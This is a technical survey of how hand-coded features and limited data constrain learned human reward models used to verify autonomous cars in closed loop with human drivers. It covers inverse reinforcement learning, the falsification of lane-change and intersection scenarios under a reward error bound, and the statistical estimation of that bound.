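# How hand-coded features and finite data limit learned human reward models in human-in-the-loop verification

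## Learned human reward models and why verification depends on them

Human-in-the-loop verification checks that a machine meets its specification when it and a modelled person keep reacting to each other in a closed loop. A car changing lanes among human drivers is in such a loop, as is an aircraft whose computer shares control with a pilot. Whether the machine is safe depends on what the person does, so the check is only as good as the prediction of the person's behaviour. Engineers often predict this behaviour by assuming that people roughly maximise a reward. The *human reward function* scores courses of action, and people are assumed to favour those with high scores. A *learned reward model* is an estimate of that function, fitted to data about the person or about people in general.

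Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property that should hold. The verifier reports whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, normally gives a counterexample, a run in which the property fails. For a device driver or a cache protocol, engineers can use a loose environment model that allows more behaviour than could really occur. Seshia et al. argue that in rush-hour traffic, such a model is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. One alternative for modelling people is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. They warn that its accuracy depends on how much the designer's hand-coded features can express and on the amount and quality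 of the data.

### A lane change as a closed loop

In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) consider a white autonomous car that is to move into a lane where a person is driving an orange car. The state x holds the position, heading and speed of both cars. The next state depends on the current state and both cars' actions: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t)), where u_R is the white car's steering and acceleration and u_H is the human driver's. The white car's controller picks the sequence of actions with the highest total reward for the white car over the next N time steps, carries out only the first action, and then plans again.

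To score a candidate sequence, the controller predicts how the orange driver will respond to it. The predicted response is the human action sequence with the highest learned reward given the candidate plan, so the controller's choice of plan depends on the learned reward model. In the example, the model predicts that the orange driver will look after her own safety and follow a trajectory that leaves room, so the white car begins to move over. If the real driver follows a slightly different trajectory, the manoeuvre can end in a collision.

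A more cautious design would treat the orange car as a moving obstacle and stay out of its way. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, call that approach physically safe but defensive and opaque, and found that a car drives more efficiently when its plans account for how people will respond to it. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, treats the situation as a leader–follower game, in which the autonomous car moves first and the human responds. A car that saves time by counting on a driver to slow down loses its safety margin if she doesn't.

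### The linear reward model

In the standard model the reward at each time step is a weighted sum,

r = w·φ,

where φ is a list of features and w a list of weights, one for each feature. A feature is a measurable aspect of the situation, and a hand-coded feature is one whose formula a designer wrote before seeing any data. Adding r over the time steps of a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions of all agents) gives its total reward R. Sadigh and her co-authors use five features for driving, and Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation, gives their formulas.

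| Feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Road boundary | proportional to c₁·exp(−c₂·d²), with d the distance to the edge of the road |
| Lane centre | the same form, with d the distance to the middle of the lane |
| Speed | (v − v_max)², with v_max the speed limit |
| Heading | the product β·n of the car's heading β and a vector n along the road |
| Other vehicles | a Gaussian hump around the other car, stretched along that car's heading |

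The designer chooses the constants, which set the shape of each curve, and only the five weights are learned from data. A model can therefore include a feature for the edge of the road and still be wrong about how quickly a driver's concern with the edge fades with distance.

Real drivers do not maximise anything exactly. The *noisily rational model* allows for this by making the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(R), so a trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely, and one higher by 2 is about 7.4 times as likely. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives this form by choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that reproduces the average feature totals in the demonstrations (recorded trajectories of people doing the task) and is otherwise as random as possible. The weights w are then fitted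 by maximum likelihood, which means finding the w that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the feature's average total in the demonstrations minus the average that the current weights predict. If the demonstrators keep further from the edge of the road than the model predicts, fitting makes the weight on the road-boundary feature more negative, and it stops when the averages agree.

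This fitting step doesn't quite match the controller in the lane-change example. The fit models the driver as noisy, but the controller plans as if the driver will always choose the single best response. The controller therefore ignores the spread of the fitted distribution, which is the only part of the model that represents a driver's inconsistency.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) still use this method in *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments*. They predict how surrounding cars will move using a reward that is a weighted sum of three features, one each for speed, headway and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and they learn the weights by maximum-entropy IRL. Their controller plans the lane change around the predicted trajectory of the car behind in the target lane.

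### Demonstrations and comparison queries

Sadigh collected demonstrations for the driving model above from a single driver, in a simulation with autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes. Ziebart and colleagues collected far more data to learn how drivers choose routes, recording 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles.

Demonstrations are not always available, because people may find it hard to show what they want from a complicated machine. With a *comparison query*, they only have to say which of two trajectories, A or B, is better. If the reward is linear and Φ(A) and Φ(B) are the trajectories' feature totals, a preference for A implies w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0, which confines the weights w to one side of a plane. Sadigh's algorithm allows for noise by making weights on the wrong side less probable instead of impossible. It also constructs each new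 pair of trajectories so that the answer will remove as much as possible of the remaining range of weights. With a simulated user whose true weights were known, the estimate came close to them within 200 queries.

The same dissertation reports a study in which real people each answered ten queries. The participants preferred the driving that their learned weights produced to driving from altered weights, yet most of them ended up with nearly the same weights. Sadigh attributes this similarity to the limitations of the features and the simulator. Too little data could also explain it, because everyone's estimate started from a common reference distribution and ten answers may have been too few to move it far. The study's results are not enough to tell whether limited features or limited data caused the similarity.

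Comparison queries also measure something slightly different from demonstrations. A person comparing two trajectories may prefer one that differs from how she drives, and verification needs a model of how she drives. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge this difference and accept stated preferences as a reasonable substitute.

### Why designers write features by hand

A reward model with few features has few weights, and a modest amount of data is enough to estimate them. In the taxi study, for example, the road network had over 300,000 segments, which the researchers described with only 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, roughly 1,850, and tested it on the other 7,403. The learned model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model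 that chose the fastest route.

The results are also readable. Ziebart and colleagues could express the learned cost of a turn or a mile of local road as a number of seconds, and found a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for every additional road segment. An engineer who knows the city can dispute such a number, which nobody can do with the parameters of a large neural network.

The older alternative is to have an expert write the model of the person and treat whatever the expert is unsure of as adversarial. Sadigh and colleagues call such models potentially "extremely conservative" and say they carry the expert's errors and biases. In the lane change example, an orange driver who may do anything physically possible can always swerve into the white car, so no lane change would pass verification. Their compromise, called *falsification*, looks for the worst behaviour only among drivers whose true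 reward lies within a fixed distance of the learned one. They prove that this is equivalent to searching all human actions whose learned reward is within twice that distance of the best.

### Three meanings of accuracy

Someone who calls a learned reward model accurate may mean that its rewards are correct, that its predictions are correct, or that a verifier using it reaches the correct verdict.

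*Closeness of rewards* compares the learned reward R with the true human reward function R†. Sadigh and colleagues define the *reward error bound* δ by requiring |R − R†| < δ on every trajectory, including those no one would ever drive. The dissertation uses a less strict measure, the angle between the learned and true weights, which makes sense only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. Researchers can compute this angle only in simulation, where they know the true weights.

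*Closeness of predicted behaviour* measures how well the model predicts what people do, which does not require the right reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's unknown reward function, without recovering that function. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why. If the true reward is linear in the features, then any behaviour with the same average feature totals earns the same average reward, whatever the weights. The argument fails if the expert cares about something the features don't capture.

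A single score for predicted behaviour can also hide failures on dangerous events. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) predicted cut-ins, in which a driver moves into a gap so tight that the car behind may have to brake hard. The best learned models were right in more than 75% of all cases, but at most 51.0% of the cut-ins they predicted took place, and they caught at most 49.0% of the cut-ins that did. They still did far better than an older model with a reward that experts had derived from physics, as only 4.4% of the cut-ins it predicted took place.

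*Correctness of the safety verdict* is whether the verifier's yes or no is right about the real system. It depends on the situation as much as on the model. With δ set to 0.1, Sadigh and colleagues found no collision in the lane change but did find one when the white car crossed an intersection.

These measures can disagree. Adding 10 to the learned reward of every trajectory raises the reward error by up to 10 but changes no predictions. If braking and accelerating earn the orange driver almost the same reward, a tiny error in the weights is enough to reverse the predicted response on which the white car plans, and the verdict may change too.

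### Where the error comes from

*Approximation error* is the error that remains even with unlimited data, because the chosen features cannot express the true reward function. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a finite feature list as a truncation of an infinite collection of functions that a full account of human preferences could use. A model has *feature misspecification* when no setting of its weights gives the true human reward function. For example, none of the five driving features refers to exits, so the model cannot represent the goal of a driver who speeds up to reach one. Fitting the model still produces weights, but they can be misleading. In an experiment in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), people guided a robot arm to keep a cup of coffee away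 from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance to a person, and it learned to avoid a nearby laptop instead. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) points out that any model will fail to capture the motives behind some human actions, so the problem is not limited to hand-coded features.

*Estimation error* comes from having a finite sample, and it shrinks as suitable data are added. The average feature totals in a few dozen recordings differ from the averages over all the driving a person will ever do, and this difference introduces error into the weights. More hours with Sadigh's single driver would give a better estimate of that driver's weights but leave everyone else's unknown. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) tested transfer between people by refitting the weights ten times, each time leaving out one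 pair of drivers. It then used the weights to rank that pair's actual choices among the manoeuvres open to them. On a scale where 1 is the best rank and 0.5 is chance, the choices averaged 0.898, and the ten pairs ranged from 0.848 to 0.934. The weights therefore transferred well to new people, though only to people doing the same task in the same study. People also adapt to the machines around them, which Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2021) count among the difficulties of applying formal methods to human–robot interaction, so recordings made before a machine arrives may poorly describe how people behave around it a year later.

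A reward function is not *identifiable* if even unlimited data of a given kind would leave several candidates that differ in ways that matter. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since it makes all behaviour equally good. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats each IRL algorithm as a rule for picking one member of the set. Under the noisily rational model, recorded driving rules out the all-zero reward, because that reward would make every trajectory equally likely. Other ambiguities remain. If every recording comes from an empty road, the feature for other vehicles is close to zero on every trajectory the driver could have taken, so any weight on it fits the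 data equally well. More recordings from the same road would not help. The lane-change verdict depends on that weight, and to learn it an engineer would need demonstrations in traffic or comparison queries that show two cars close together.

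## How an error in the learned reward changes a safety verdict

A wrong weight on the feature for other vehicles changes the lane-change verdict only if it makes the orange driver behave differently and that behaviour leads to a collision. Sadigh and colleagues use falsification to search for such collisions, and they use comparison queries to estimate how large an error the search has to allow for.

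The paper attributes the error in the learned reward both to the learning method's assumptions, such as linearity and a complete list of features, and to too little training data. A single bound on the reward error, δ, has to cover both.

In 2014, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and others in the same group handled uncertainty differently, building a probabilistic model of drivers for use in verification. Seshia and colleagues cite it as an example of a convex Markov decision process, a model in which the probability that an action leads to a given next state is known only to within a range. These ranges can be wide where data are scarce, so they can represent estimation error. But a designer still chooses the states, and a range computed from the sample size doesn't account for anything those states leave out.

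### The falsification problem

The starting positions and speeds of both cars are fixed, and so is the white car's plan, which is the best plan if the orange driver responds as the learned reward R predicts. The falsification problem is to find the sequence of human actions u that gives the white car its lowest reward, where u must be the orange driver's best choice under some reward function R† that is within δ of R on every trajectory.

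The white car's own reward is the measure of safety. It includes a term for avoiding the other car, and in the two driving cases below, a negative value corresponds to a collision. If the search finds a negative value, it has produced a counterexample, which is a specific series of steering and acceleration inputs for the orange car.

The problem covers one planning horizon and holds the white car's plan fixed. The real controller replans at every step, so it might brake once the orange car departs from the prediction. A counterexample therefore shows that the plan is unsafe if the white car follows it to the end.

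The condition on R† is awkward because a computer can't try every function within δ of R. There are infinitely many, and most have no formula that anyone could write down.

### Why a search over rewards reduces to a search over actions

Sadigh and colleagues prove that the search over functions is unnecessary. Let u* be the response that the learned model predicts, and let R* be its learned reward, the highest available to the orange driver given the white car's plan. Their theorem is that a sequence u is the best choice under some reward within δ of R exactly when

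R(u) > R* − 2δ.

Suppose first that u is the best choice under some such R†. Then R†(u) ≥ R†(u*), because nothing beats u under R†. The two reward functions differ by less than δ on any trajectory, so R(u) > R†(u) − δ, and likewise R†(u*) > R(u*) − δ. Chaining the three inequalities gives

R(u) > R†(u) − δ ≥ R†(u*) − δ > R(u*) − 2δ.

The factor of two arises because the model can undervalue u by almost δ and overvalue u* by almost δ at the same time.

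Conversely, if the learned reward of u exceeds R* − 2δ, we can construct a reward function that makes u optimal by adding δ to the learned reward of u and subtracting δ from that of every other sequence. Then u scores more than R* − δ, while every other sequence scores at most R* − δ. For example, if R* is 5 and δ is 0.1, a manoeuvre with a learned reward of 4.85 now scores 4.95, while the predicted response scores 4.9.

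This half of the published proof contains a small error. The constructed function lies at a distance of exactly δ from R, but the condition requires a distance of less than δ. Since R(u) is strictly greater than R* − 2δ, using a number slightly smaller than δ in the construction fixes the error.

The remaining problem is an ordinary optimisation over the orange car's steering and acceleration with one added constraint. A standard numerical solver took 0.25 seconds on average to solve it.

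*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar set of near-best responses in games where a leader moves first and a follower may choose any response whose payoff is within a fixed margin of the best. It observes that a small error in the follower's payoffs leads to responses that fall short of the best by a proportionally small amount, which is the easy half of the theorem above. A slight change in the follower's payoffs can also switch the follower to a response that is far worse for the leader, much like the lane change's sensitivity to tiny errors.

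Gan and colleagues choose the leader's plan that does best against the worst near-best response, whereas Sadigh and colleagues only test a plan that the controller has already chosen. Choosing a plan this way is much harder than testing one. For games with finitely many actions, Gan and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best such plan in time polynomial in the size of the game and the precision required. A fast falsifier can therefore show that a lane-change plan is fragile without giving an efficient way to find a more robust one.

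### Missing features and inconsistent drivers

The proof doesn't use features or weights, so the theorem holds even if the true reward is non-linear or depends on something the designer never thought of, as long as the effect on total reward stays below δ. If a driver dislikes letting other cars in, and this changes her total reward by at most 0.08 on any trajectory, then a search with δ = 0.1 covers her even though the model has no such feature, assuming the rest of the model is nearly exact. This is an advantage over most ways of expressing uncertainty about a learned model, which vary the weights but keep the list of features fixed.

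The drawback of this generality is that the proof relies on an unrealistic reward function. It favours one trajectory and penalises every other, even those that differ from it by a millimetre. No driver has such preferences, so the search may return a collision that only an unrealistic reward function would produce. This is a milder form of the spurious bug reports that led researchers to learn models of people.

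A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the driver maximises her true reward exactly. If she can fall short of the maximum by up to η, the same three inequalities give R(u) > R* − 2δ − η, so the search has to be wider. The noisily rational model indicates how large η could be. If the verifier keeps the reward scale used in the fit, a search with δ = 0.1 includes only trajectories at least 82% (exp(−0.2)) as probable as the predicted response.

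The set covers a very small part of what the model predicts. Suppose the reward falls off quadratically around its peak. If the driver chose only one steering value and one acceleration value, the model would give her an 18% chance of staying inside the set. Over five time steps she chooses ten values, and the chance drops to about two in a million. Her average shortfall would be 5 units of reward, against an allowance of 0.2. A driver who behaved exactly as the fitted model predicts would almost always do something the search had not considered, unless δ were large enough to cover both her inconsistency and the model's error.

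### Estimating δ from comparison queries

The theorem is only as useful as the value of δ, and nobody can measure δ directly because nobody knows the true reward. Sadigh and colleagues estimate it from comparisons. Write Δ(A) for the model's error on trajectory A, meaning the true reward minus the learned one. If a person prefers A to B, they conclude that R†(A) > R†(B), which rearranges to

Δ(A) − Δ(B) > R(B) − R(A).

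The right-hand side, the *gap*, is the known margin by which the model scores B above A. The left-hand side, χ, is the difference between two unknown errors. Each answer therefore shows whether χ is above or below the gap. If the gap is 0.3 and the person picks A, χ is above 0.3. If she picks B, as the model predicts, the answer shows only that χ is below 0.3, which is compatible with no error.

The method treats the values of χ from M queries as independent draws from one distribution and estimates, for each gap, the probability that χ lies below it. This probability can't decrease as the gap grows, so the method uses the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that makes the recorded answers most likely.

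Suppose, for example, that five queries have gaps of −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the person picks A, B, A, B, B. Scoring each B as 1 (χ is below the gap) and each A as 0 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third scores are in the wrong order, so the fit replaces both with their average, giving 0, ½, ½, 1, 1.

To find all such averages at once, we can sort the queries by gap and draw a path on squared paper that moves one step right for each A and one step up for each B. A string stretched tightly underneath the path, from its start to its end, traces the lower part of the path's convex hull. Each straight piece of string covers a group of queries that share one probability, which is the fraction of steps in that group that go up. Sorting takes time proportional to M log M and the rest takes time proportional to M, so the calculation takes negligible time compared with asking people questions.

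The last step is to choose a tolerated error ε and set 2δ so that the estimated probability of |χ| exceeding 2δ is less than ε. Using χ is valid because the theorem also holds under the weaker condition that the learned difference in reward between any two trajectories is within 2δ of the true difference. This condition works better here than the original definition of δ because a constant added to every trajectory's reward no longer counts as an error.

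### How fast the estimate improves

Statisticians call data of this kind *current status* data. In medicine, for example, a blood test at age 30 reveals whether a person has had an infection by that age, but not when. Here the gap corresponds to the age at testing and χ to the age at infection. *Maximum smoothed likelihood estimation and smoothed maximum likelihood estimation* (Groeneboom, Jongbloed and Witte, 2010) describes the same estimator, including the string construction, and sets out what is known about its accuracy.

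At any one point, the error in the estimated probability shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of answers. If an experimenter could observe χ directly, the error would shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many yes/no answers, compared with four times as many direct measurements. With 100 queries, n^(−1/3) is 0.22 and n^(−1/2) is 0.10, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem.

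The largest error over the whole range matters more if an engineer wants to read off a quantile. Groeneboom and colleagues give a rate of n^(−1/3) log n for this error, and *Uniform convergence rate of nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator* (Malov, 2019) improves it to n^(−1/3) (log n)^(1/3) under further conditions. An analyst who assumes that the distribution is smooth can reach n^(−2/5) at a given point. Sadigh and colleagues mention a stronger assumption, that χ is roughly Gaussian, which leaves only a couple of parameters to estimate.

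These rates depend on two conditions worth checking in the driving problem. The gaps must be spread over the whole range in which χ can fall. To learn how often errors exceed 0.2, an experimenter has to ask about pairs whose learned rewards differ by about 0.2, because queries about pairs with nearly equal rewards contribute little. The gap must also be independent of χ, which it is not if, for example, the model makes its largest errors on trajectories to which it gives extreme rewards.

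A margin of error for the result is also hard to calculate. *The nonparametric bootstrap for the current status model* (2017) explains that the usual method for constructing a confidence interval requires critical values of an unusual limiting distribution and a consistent estimate of a density. Sadigh and colleagues report their value of δ without an interval.

### The two driving cases

Sadigh and colleagues applied the method to two simulated encounters between the white car and the orange car. In both, the cars pass safely if the orange driver follows the learned reward. The researchers then increased δ and recorded the white car's lowest reward at each value.

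| Scenario | Tried without a collision | Tried with a collision | Threshold for a collision | Verdict at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | δ = 0.025, a riskier manoeuvre | δ = 0.15 | δ = 0.11 | pass |
| Intersection | δ = 0.015, the cars come closer | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | fail |

A person answered 100 comparison queries, and δ = 0.1 was chosen based on the answers. The two verdicts differ because this value is just below the lane-change threshold and well above the intersection threshold.

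The method of Sadigh and colleagues supports the claim that at least one human reward function more than 0.11 away from the learned one leads to a collision. They state that collision avoidance fails for every reward function at least that far away, but many of these are harmless, including the learned reward plus 10.

The thresholds may also be too high. In the intersection case, the curve of the white car's lowest reward against δ has bumps, which the researchers attribute to the solver getting stuck in local optima. A larger δ only adds to the orange driver's options, so the true minimum can never rise. Wherever the computed curve rises, the solver has missed a worse action that it had already found at a smaller δ. A collision that the solver finds is a real counterexample within the model, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists unless the solver is certain to reach the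 global minimum. The lane change passes by a margin of 0.01, so a missed collision slightly below the reported threshold would reverse the verdict.

### What the figure of 0.74 means

Sadigh and colleagues say that they chose δ = 0.1 "for confidence level of ε = 0.74", but a few pages earlier they define ε as the tolerated error and 1 − ε as the confidence level. Sadigh repeats both the definition and the later wording in her dissertation, so neither text makes clear which they meant. Up to 26% of pairs may have errors that differ by more than 0.2 if 0.74 is the confidence level, or up to 74% if it is the tolerated error.

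Even the more favourable reading gives a low level of confidence for a safety claim, and the verdict on the lane change depends on that level. Suppose that χ is Gaussian with mean zero and that 74% of pairs fall within 0.2. Its standard deviation is then about 0.18, and δ would have to be 0.17 to cover 95% of pairs or 0.23 to cover 99%. Both values are above the threshold of 0.11, so the lane change would also fail at these levels. Under these assumptions, it passes only if the engineer accepts covering less than about 78% of pairs. On the less favourable reading, covering 95% of pairs would take a δ of about 0.59.

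### From a quantile to a guarantee

The theorem requires a bound that holds for every pair of trajectories, but the queries provide only a quantile, which describes most pairs drawn the way the experimenter generated the queries. A higher confidence level would not close this gap. Sadigh and colleagues say that their method yields "statistical verification guarantees for the learned reward function", but the probability in that guarantee is a share of trajectory pairs, not the probability that the orange driver stays within the set that the verifier searched. A coverage guarantee of the kind conformal prediction offers would concern the second probability.

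The two probabilities can differ widely because a driver picks the trajectory with the highest true reward rather than a random one, which makes her more likely to pick trajectories that the model has undervalued. If the model badly undervalues one manoeuvre in a hundred, the driver may choose that manoeuvre nearly every time it is available.

A missing feature makes this worse because the errors it causes are correlated. Suppose the driver who dislikes letting other cars in dislikes it much more strongly than in the earlier example. The model still describes her well on an open road. But once the white car starts to move over, the model undervalues every trajectory in which she speeds up to close the gap, and these are the trajectories that end in a collision. A hundred comparisons on open road would show small errors and produce a small δ.

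Sadigh and colleagues also assume that errors are symmetric, so that the model is as likely to overvalue a trajectory as to undervalue it. They need this assumption only to recover the distribution of Δ. An engineer who reads 2δ directly from the distribution of χ doesn't need to assume symmetry but still relies on independence.

The method assumes that every answer is consistent with a fixed true reward, so when the person answering presses the wrong button, it counts the mistake as an error in the model. Random mistakes of this kind will tend to make δ too large, which errs on the side of caution.

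### What people compare when they answer

Inferring "A has the higher true reward" from "she prefers A" rests on an assumption about people that experiments have cast doubt on. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares two accounts of how people answer. The first, which Sadigh and colleagues assume, is that people favour the trajectory with the larger total reward. The second is that they favour the trajectory with less *regret*, meaning the one that comes closer to the best possible result in that situation. The regret account described human answers better, and reward functions learned with it performed better.

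The two accounts can disagree about short clips of driving. Suppose two clips begin in the same position. In one, the driver keeps her speed and ends close behind a stopped lorry. In the other, she brakes early and ends with room to spare. The first clip may have the larger total reward so far, because it has lost no speed, but a viewer who thinks about what happens next will prefer the second. The calculation of δ would then count the viewer's foresight as an error in the learned reward. In other pairs, the same mismatch could hide a real error.

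The 2022 work also shows theoretically that if people answer according to regret, and a learner has unlimited answers covering every possible comparison, the regret model identifies exactly which behaviour is optimal. The total-reward model does not always do so, even when people answer according to total reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, nevertheless describes total reward as the most common model and notes that it remains attractive because it is simpler to learn with. For falsification, this means that interpreting comparisons as statements about total reward may lead to the wrong best response, and δ does not include the size of that error.

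### A feature too rare to affect the estimate

A feature missing from the model can go undetected through the whole procedure. Suppose that such a feature is active in 1% of trajectories, and that an experimenter draws trajectories at random for 100 queries, two per query. The probability that the feature is active in none of the 200 trajectories is 0.99^200, or about 0.13, so in roughly one such experiment out of eight, the answers contain no information about the feature. For a feature active in 0.1% of trajectories, the probability is 0.82.

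With 150 queries, the probability of missing the 1% feature entirely falls to about 5%. But the feature still hardly affects the chosen δ, because it is active in only about 2% of pairs, and a δ that covers 95% of pairs can leave all of those out. This remains true even with 10,000 queries, about 200 of which would contain the feature. To account for the feature, the engineer would have to set ε below 2% and then estimate the extreme tail of the distribution from yes/no answers, with the slow convergence described above.

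A query that includes the feature may also fail to reveal the error. For example, if the feature is worth 0.5 to the driver and the model favours the trajectory without it by 0.3, her answer will contradict the model. But if the model favours that trajectory by 0.6, she will agree with the model, and the error will go unnoticed.

In a pair where only one trajectory has the feature, the errors differ by 0.5, so a valid δ would be at least 0.25. The lane change has a threshold of 0.11, so it should fail, but it passes with the estimated δ of 0.1. A situation that arises in 1% of lane changes would occur about once every five days for a car that changes lanes 20 times a day. The designer could write queries about the feature, but only after suspecting that it matters, and by then adding the feature to the model would be simpler.

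### Methods that do not rely on one value of δ

Other researchers also search near the predicted behaviour but define "near" differently. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that has to avoid a walking person. The robot's model allows for two destinations, but the person walks straight between them. The method keeps every human action whose probability under the current model exceeds a threshold, which the designer still has to choose. It then treats these actions as equally possible and computes everywhere the person could get to. Moderately wrong probabilities do less harm because the method uses them only to decide which actions to keep. It also updates the model as the person moves, so the predicted region can shrink when she behaves as expected. The 2δ constraint is similar,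 since under the noisily rational model it amounts to a threshold on a response's probability relative to that of the best response.

He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, do not choose a single limit. They study robots that help people with physical tasks, such as scratching an itch, and search for human movements that make the robot fail while staying close to normal movement. They measure closeness with a neural network trained to tell normal movements from altered ones. They argue that it is unclear what limit to set for a person, so they compute the robot's worst performance at every level of closeness. Sadigh and colleagues' curve of the white car's reward against δ is a simple version of this. In a study with ordinary users and one expert who was trying to make the robot fail, the search produced failures more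 effectively than manual effort, and the curve predicted how well the robot did in use. However, the measure of normal movement came from a simulated person, so any errors in that simulation also affect the measure.

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) replaces the error bound with an assumption about priorities. The robot doesn't know the human reward function, but its designers assume it is minus infinity in any unsafe state, so a person always puts avoiding a collision first. They also assume that the person allows for the robot acting cautiously, such as by braking, and that she takes one of a known set of actions whenever she can't guarantee safety. The rest of her reward can be anything, including features nobody has listed, and δ doesn't need to be estimated. The assumption doesn't protect against a collision if the driver of the orange car hasn't noticed the white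 car.

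## Theory of missing or wrong features

How large δ has to be depends partly on how much of a person's reward the chosen features cannot express. Abbeel and Ng address this at the end of their theoretical results. They write the true reward in a state s as

r†(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s),

where the *residual* e(s) is the part of the reward that the weighted features leave unexplained. Judged by the true reward, their algorithm does worse than the expert by no more than a constant times the largest residual in any state.

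The constant follows from how the algorithm works. It looks for a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each state) whose average feature totals are close to the expert's. When these totals match, the w·φ part of the total reward matches too, so only the residuals can differ. Abbeel and Ng discount future rewards by a factor γ per step, so residuals of at most e_max add up to at most e_max/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the residuals raise the expert's total reward and lower the learner's by this amount, which doubles the loss. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a bound for a related algorithm that contains this same term, 2e_max/(1 − γ). The other terms in their bound shrink with more demonstrations, longer recordings or more computation, but this one doesn't. With γ = 0.99, a residual of 0.01 can put the learner's total reward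 up to 2 below the expert's, where a reward of 1 per step would total 100.

The bound is less useful to a verifier than to someone building an imitator. It concerns how well the learner does by the driver's standards, and two manoeuvres that are almost equally good for the orange driver can affect the white car very differently. The bound also does not cover the fitted weights. If the fitted weights had the smallest residual, the reward error over N steps would be at most N·e_max, so with a residual of 0.02 over five steps it could reach the full δ of 0.1 that Sadigh and colleagues allowed. But fitting picks the weights that make the recordings most probable, and these can leave a much larger residual in states that the recordings rarely include.

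### A floor under the prediction error

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound something closer to what a verifier needs, the difference between the predicted distribution of trajectories and the person's actual one. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average amount by which the log-probability of the person's trajectories is higher under the true distribution than under the model. They consider rewards that are linear in the features and don't assume that any of these rewards explains the person. The divergence then splits into two parts:

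divergence of the fitted model = divergence of the best model in the class + excess.

Approximation error is the part of the total error that remains however many demonstrations there are. The excess is estimation error, which provably falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

Even a low floor can matter for rare events. If the floor is 0.02 and the best model gives a cut-in a probability of 1%, the true probability could be as high as about 3.5%. The floor also applies only to the situations where the demonstrations took place. In other situations, different weights may be best, and the weights that were best for the demonstrations may do far worse.

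*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) widens its confidence region to allow for a reward that is only approximately linear. This resembles the use of δ in falsification and has the same weakness, since someone has to know how far the reward is from linear.

A feature can also be present but wrong, for example because a sensor overestimates distances. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses comparison queries in which the learner uses φ + Δφ instead of the true feature difference φ. The slope of the likelihood then no longer averages to zero at the true weights, so the fitted weights remain wrong even as the number of answers grows. A hand-coded distance feature that falls off too quickly would have the same effect.

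### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, ask how much a learner can lose by observing the wrong features. They assume the true reward is w*·φ(s), with w* scaled to length 1, and that the learner observes Aφ(s) instead of φ(s). The matrix A is the learner's *worldview*. In the simplest case, A deletes some features, but it can also mix or reweight them.

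Some changes in the true features make no difference to what the learner observes. These form the kernel of A, the set of vectors v with Av = 0. The *teaching risk* is the largest effect that such a change, if its length is at most 1, can have on the true reward:

ρ = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

ρ lies between 0 and 1. If A deletes features, ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the deleted features. For example, if two features are equally important and the learner observes only one, ρ is about 0.71.

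Their main theorem bounds the gap in true reward between the person demonstrating and the learner:

gap < τ/σ + ρ·D.

Here τ is the remaining mismatch between their average feature totals, as the learner observes them. σ is the smallest factor by which A scales any direction perpendicular to the kernel, so when σ is small, A shrinks some relevant difference until it is hard to detect. D is the largest distance between the true feature totals of any two policies. More demonstrations can reduce τ, but ρ and D don't depend on the data.

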